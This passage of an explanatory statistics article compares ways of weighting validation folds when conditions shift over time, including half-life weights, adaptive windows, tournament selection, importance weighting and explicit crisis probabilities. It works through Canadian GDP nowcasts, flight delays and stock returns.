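A simulation shows the trade-off. The target depends on four predictors, and the most useful one changes slowly, from the first in the distant past to the fourth now. Each configuration uses one predictor. With a record of 160 periods and ten observations in each, weighting all folds equally tended to select the first predictor, by then the worst choice, because most folds came from the time when it was best. Using only the newest fold avoided this, but noise often led to a poor choice. Halving a fold's weight for every two to three periods of age worked best, with a third of the excess error that came from using the newest fold alone.

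### Earnings and flight delays

Baranovski then tried the weights on two real records. The first task was to predict the hourly wages of full-time U.S. workers from a single characteristic, using surveys covering 1975 to 2025. A worker's sex was the best predictor through 1982, and education was from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers per year, using only the newest fold worked best because it followed the change almost at once. The half-life rule took until 1988 to catch up, and equal weights took until 1990.

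With 100 or fewer workers per year, the newest fold did three to four times worse than the half-life rule, because one small sample was too little data to rank the predictors reliably. Compared with the best ρ, equal weights raised prediction error by at most about 0.7 percent, while relying on the newest fold raised it by about 4 percent with 25 workers per year.

The second record covers U.S. flight delays from 2010 to 2025, with departure hour, airline, origin, destination and day of the week as candidate predictors. Departure hour was best in 137 of 186 months. In the other months a different predictor led by a small margin, usually for only a month or two, so the change was often over by the time it appeared in the newest fold. With 250 or more flights a month, equal weights did best and the newest fold did worst. The newest fold still lost when Baranovski scored it on every flight in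 the month, so adding data did not solve the problem. With 100 or fewer flights a month, all the weightings did far worse because the models had too little training data.

Weighting by season did not help either. When a predictor other than departure hour led in one month, it led again in the same month a year later only 12 percent of the time.

### What age weights do to the last crisis

The Canadian record has one GDP figure per month, which by the noise argument favors spreading the weight widely. Age weights would also shrink the influence of the 2008 crisis. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2018 scores each of the pool's 123 months separately and halves the weights at a steady rate. The 12 crisis months, which are the oldest, then get these shares of the total weight:

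| Half-life of the weights | Weight on the crisis months | Choice between models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 9.8% | B |
| 60 months | 4.7% | B |
| 24 months | 1.2% | A |
| 12 months | 0.1% | A |

As before, model A is better in calm months and model B is better in a crisis, with a break-even crisis share of about 3 percent. Validation selects A with any half-life shorter than about 39 months. A forecaster who adopts age weights to deal with gradual change therefore also makes a strong assumption about crises, perhaps without noticing.

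Recent folds help once a crisis is under way, if it lasts long enough. The longest stretch in which departure hour was not the best predictor of flight delays was 15 months, spanning the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. But a forecaster choosing a model before the crisis has no folds from it.

Baranovski extends the limit to recurring conditions by measuring how much the conditions of two periods differ instead of how far apart the periods are in time. An old fold can then count as close to the period of use if its conditions are similar, but the fold helps only if the final model's recent training data also come from similar conditions. At the end of 2018, a short training window would have contained only calm months, so even under this version of the theory the forecaster would have had little reason to favor the 2008 folds.

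### Letting the data choose the validation window

A forecaster who does not know how fast conditions are changing can try to estimate how far back to look. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, do this separately for each pair of models:

1. For every validation observation, subtract one model's loss from the other's.
2. Average these differences over the latest period, the latest two periods, and so on back to the start.
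3. Give each average a noise allowance, which is larger when the differences vary a lot or the window has few observations.
4. Estimate each window's bias by comparing its average with those of all shorter windows. Only the part of a gap that exceeds the two noise allowances counts as bias.
5. Use the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise allowance, and keep the model with the lower average loss in that window.

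In symbols, let Δₖ be the average difference over the last k periods and ψₖ its noise allowance. The estimated bias is

φₖ = the largest value of |Δₖ − Δᵢ| − (ψₖ + ψᵢ) over all i ≤ k, or zero if that value is negative

With more than two models, the method runs a knockout tournament in which the winner of each pair advances. Using the difference between two models' results cancels out luck that affects both.

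Han and colleagues compared this method with fixed windows on two real data sets. One task was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, which drifted slowly. The other was to predict the prices of apartments sold in Dubai from 2008 to 2023, where conditions changed more abruptly. Lower numbers are better:

| Validation window | Share of papers, excess squared error (× 1,000) | Apartment prices, mean squared error |
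|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the data | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Latest period only | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods, or all available | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method avoided the large mistakes, though it was not the best in either column. Always using 256 periods would have worked well for the papers but worst of all for the apartments. A fixed window of 16 periods would have matched the adaptive method on both tasks, but nobody could have known that in advance.

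The method selects a model for the current period, so a forecaster in a calm month gets a model suited to calm months. Suppose the forecaster is choosing between models A and B at the end of 2018, and A's lead in squared error during calm months averages 1.56 with a standard deviation of 3. With the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments, the noise allowance is about 0.7 for the 111 calm months. Extending the window to include the crisis raises the allowance to 3.5, because the differences then vary far more, and adds an estimated bias of about 0.9. The method therefore uses a window that excludes the crisis and selects A. It treats the crisis months as out of date, which would be correct after a persistent shift.

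Han and colleagues recognize that shifts often follow patterns, such as seasons and trends. They leave to future work methods that detect such patterns and use data from the more distant past.

### Choosing the model and its training window together

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the choice of training data. A flexible model needs many observations, but a long training window may include conditions that no longer hold. A simple model needs fewer observations, so it can use a shorter window. Because the best window depends on the model, choosing one before the other can miss the best combination.

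Their method is called Adaptive Tournament Model Selection (ATOMS). The candidates are linear models and random forests with various hyperparameters and training windows from one month to the full history. In each round, ATOMS picks one candidate at random and compares it with all the others. Those that beat it go on to the next round, and if none do, it wins. Each comparison uses its own validation window, chosen much as above.

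Capponi and colleagues tested ATOMS on the returns of 17 U.S. industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, with 129 predictors. The table shows average R², measured against a forecast of zero, so a negative number means that predicting zero would have been better:

| Validation method | Whole period | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
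| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All earlier months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| 5-fold cross-validation on the last 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

Over the whole period, ATOMS improved on the best fixed window by 14 percent. In the last two recessions its lead was only 0.002, so the evidence for a large advantage in recessions comes from 1990.

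Capponi and colleagues attribute the 1990 result to the method's use of recent data after an oil shock with no precedent in the record. But the data begin in September 1987, so only 33 to 37 months of history were available during that recession. The 32-month window and the full history differ by at most five months, including October 1987, when the stock market crashed. Much of the difference between the fixed windows in 1990 may therefore depend on whether the validation data included the crash. The recession also lasted only five months in this data set.

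The opposite was true in the later recessions. In 2007–2009, validating on the last 32 months gave an R² of about zero, whereas using all earlier months gave 0.039. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a longer window can help in a crisis because it makes the comparison more stable and may include earlier crises that resemble the current one more than the preceding calm months do. The results can't separate these two benefits, but they are a good reason not to assume that recent validation data are best in a crisis.

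This approach would need changes to work for the Canadian nowcasts. Capponi and colleagues have daily returns, and they randomly assign 80 percent of each month's trading days to training and 20 percent to validation. A candidate can therefore train on some days of a crisis month and be validated on others, which is closer to filling gaps than to forecasting. GDP has only one figure per month, so a month can't be split this way. A forecaster could use the errors from an expanding window in the tournament instead, but would have very few of them for estimating bias and noise.

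### Folds from different market conditions

An alternative to weighting months by age is to build each fold from a different kind of market and look for a configuration that does reasonably well in all of them. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (Le Grice, 2026) does this with three yearly folds, 2022 to 2024. The S&P 500 fell by 19 percent in 2022, then rose by 26 percent in 2023 and 25 percent in 2024. For each fold, the models train on all data from 2015 up to the start of that year. They predict which of about 300 large U.S. stocks will be in the top or bottom tenth of the next day's returns, and a simulated portfolio buys the likely winners and bets against the likely losers.

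The score rewards average performance over the three years and penalizes a bad result in any one of them. Let r̄ be the average annual return, s̄ the average Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) and d̄ the average of each year's largest fall from a peak. The score is

0.4 × (r̄ / 0.15) + 0.4 × (s̄ / 1.5) − 0.2 × (d̄ / 0.10) − penalties

The penalty for losses is 1.5 × (loss / 0.15)², where the loss is the worst year's. Similar penalties apply to negative Sharpe ratios and large falls. A return below −20 percent in any year adds a further penalty of 10 points, which effectively rules the configuration out.

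Suppose a configuration returns 40 percent in each of two years and −10 percent in the third. Its average return of 23 percent adds 0.62 to the score, but the loss subtracts 0.67, so one moderately bad year cancels all the credit for high average returns. Because the penalty is quadratic, a loss twice as large would subtract four times as much.

In the 2025 test, a combination of XGBoost and a neural network called TabNet returned 51 percent, compared with 18 percent for the S&P 500. XGBoost alone returned 34 percent and TabNet alone 9 percent. These results don't show whether the three folds helped, because Le Grice did not also tune the same models on a single year. Le Grice acknowledges this and notes that one test year gives little statistical power. The stocks were members of the index at the end of the sample, so companies that had dropped out were excluded, which inflates the returns.

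The 51 percent return also looks fragile. When Le Grice added random noise equal to 5 percent of each predictor's standard deviation, the return fell to 25 percent. It was 34 percent with 10 percent noise and 3 percent with 20 percent noise. Because the return halved after such a small change and then partly recovered with more noise, much of it probably came from a few lucky trades.

The folds may also not be very different from each other. Le Grice used a statistical test to confirm that returns and volatility had different distributions in the three years. But the same test also distinguished every quarter of 2025 from every other quarter, so two periods don't have to differ much to pass it. The market crash of early 2020 appears only in the training data, so none of the three folds tests how a model behaves in a sudden crisis.

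### Weighting toward a known target

If the forecaster knows what kinds of cases the model will face, the weights follow from a formula. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, consider the situation where the distribution of the predictors changes but their relation to the target stays the same. This is called covariate shift. If q(x) is the probability of predictor values x in the validation data and p(x) is their probability in the period of use, then

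Σ p(x) × loss(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × loss(x)

The left side is the expected loss in the period of use. The right side is the expected loss in the validation data, with each loss multiplied by p(x)/q(x). Weighting validation losses by this ratio therefore removes the bias caused by the shift, if the forecaster knows the ratio and q(x) is never zero where p(x) is positive. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* describes cross-validation scores as heavily biased without these weights.

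A forecaster could raise the Canadian pool's crisis share from 9.8 percent to the test period's 41.7 percent by multiplying each squared error from a crisis month by 4.27 and each one from a calm month by 0.65. The weighted average error would be noisier, though. By the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw², the 123 weighted months would carry about as much information as 57 equally weighted ones, even if all the months were independent.

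Estimating the ratio is difficult when there are many predictors. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, match a few summary figures instead. They consider mapping tasks, such as mapping air pollution, where measuring stations are concentrated in some areas but the model must predict everywhere. They describe each prediction by its local conditions and its distance from the nearest training observation, and sort both into classes. They choose weights so that each class makes up the same share of the weighted validation data as of the map.

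In simulations, weighted cross-validation removed or greatly reduced the bias when the validation cases covered the full range of cases on the map. For nitrogen dioxide in Germany, ordinary cross-validation gave higher error estimates than the weighted version because the stations over-represented places that were hard to predict.

This method suits mapping because the whole map is available before anyone makes a prediction. A forecaster in December 2018 had no equivalent information about the months of 2020. Baranovski makes the general point that these methods need a target distribution that is known or sampled, and the distribution in a future period is neither.

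Knowing the crisis share would not be enough either. In mapping, the distance from the nearest training observation affects how hard a prediction is. Crises raise the same problem, because the Canadian validation data show only how models handle a first crisis. For months in a second crisis, the ratio would have a zero in the denominator, and reweighting the 2008 months cannot fix that.

A nowcaster gets some of the missing information later. By May 1, 2020, April's payments data were available, although GDP was not. The nowcaster could then have given more weight to past months with similar payments. But the relation between automated transfers and GDP had reversed since 2008, so the assumption behind the weights was false when they would have mattered most.

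### Stating the chance of a crisis

The simplest way to deal with an unknown crisis share is to choose one openly. The forecaster measures each configuration's mean squared error in calm months, C, and in crisis months, K, and puts them into the earlier formula, (1 − p) × C + p × K. Here p is the expected crisis share, so a 10 percent chance of a ten-month crisis in the next 24 months gives p = 0.1 × 10/24, or 4.2 percent. For models A and B, the scores are:

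| Stated chance of a ten-month crisis | Crisis share p | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 2.6 | A |
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.1 | 3.5 | A |
| 10% | 4.2% | 5.1 | 4.5 | B |
| 25% | 10.4% | 11.3 | 7.4 | B |
| 50% | 20.8% | 21.6 | 12.2 | B |

The forecaster only needs to judge whether the probability of a crisis is above or below about 7 percent. Colleagues who disagree about the probability can see whether their disagreement affects the choice. GDP records also go back much further than the payments data, so a forecaster can base the probability on many more crises than the one available for validation.

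With 64 configurations, the forecaster can calculate which one scores best at each value of p. Each configuration's score is a straight line in p, so most of the 64 will probably never score best. The others form a sequence from the best configuration for calm months to the best for crises. A configuration that scores best over a wide range of p is a fairly safe choice.

Drawing a fixed number of crisis months into each fold has a similar effect. One crisis month in a fold of 24 (4.2 percent) corresponds to a 10 percent chance of a ten-month crisis, two correspond to a 20 percent chance, and so on. With one crisis month per fold, B has the lower RMSE, 2.12 compared with 2.26 for A, as in the 10 percent row of the table.

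Separate scoring is the better of the two methods because it uses all 12 crisis months and all 111 calm ones. Five folds with one crisis month each would use at most five of the 12, and the resulting choice could depend on which ones the forecaster drew. Fixed draws also allow only whole numbers of crisis months, while separate scoring lets the forecaster set p to any value. The main advantage of fixed draws is that they work with software designed for folds.

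### Choosing by the worst fold

A forecaster unwilling to state a probability might choose the configuration with the lowest error in its worst fold. This guards against choosing a model that does well on average but fails badly in one period. With the five consecutive Canadian blocks, the worst fold for both A and B is the one with the crisis, and the forecaster picks B because it has the lower RMSE there.

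In this case the rule gives a sensible answer, but it ignores everything that happens in the other four blocks. Consider a third model, D, which is slightly better than B in a crisis and much worse in calm months:

| | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in each calm month | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Error in each crisis month | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| RMSE in the worst block (12 crisis months of 24) | 7.11 | 5.08 | 4.91 |
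| RMSE in a period with 10 crisis months of 24 | 6.50 | 4.68 | 4.71 |
| Score with a 10 percent chance of a crisis | 5.1 | 4.5 | 13.2 |

Worst-fold selection picks D because half the months in the worst block are crisis months. Choosing by that block amounts to setting p at 50 percent, which is higher than the share in the pandemic test period. D is slightly worse than B even in a period with as many crisis months as the pandemic, and its error is more than twice B's in calm years.

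The rule also depends on how the forecaster forms the folds, because they imply a probability p even if the forecaster never states one. With five random folds from the pool, the fold with the most crisis months will typically contain about four, so the implied p falls to about 17 percent and B wins.

Worst-fold selection makes more sense when the record contains several crises with different causes, each in its own fold, and the forecaster can't say which kind is most likely to return. A model that relies on a pattern found in only one crisis would do badly in another fold. The rule can't provide this protection when the record contains a single crisis.

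Stating a probability doesn't solve that problem either, because K still comes from 2008. But the forecaster can check how wrong K would have to be to change the choice. With a 10 percent chance of a crisis, B stays ahead of A as long as B's crisis error, which was 7 points in validation, is below 8.0. A would also overtake B if A's crisis error fell from 10 points to about 9.2. A flexible model could plausibly improve that much with the 2008 crisis in its training data, so B's win at this probability is much less secure than the validation scores suggest.
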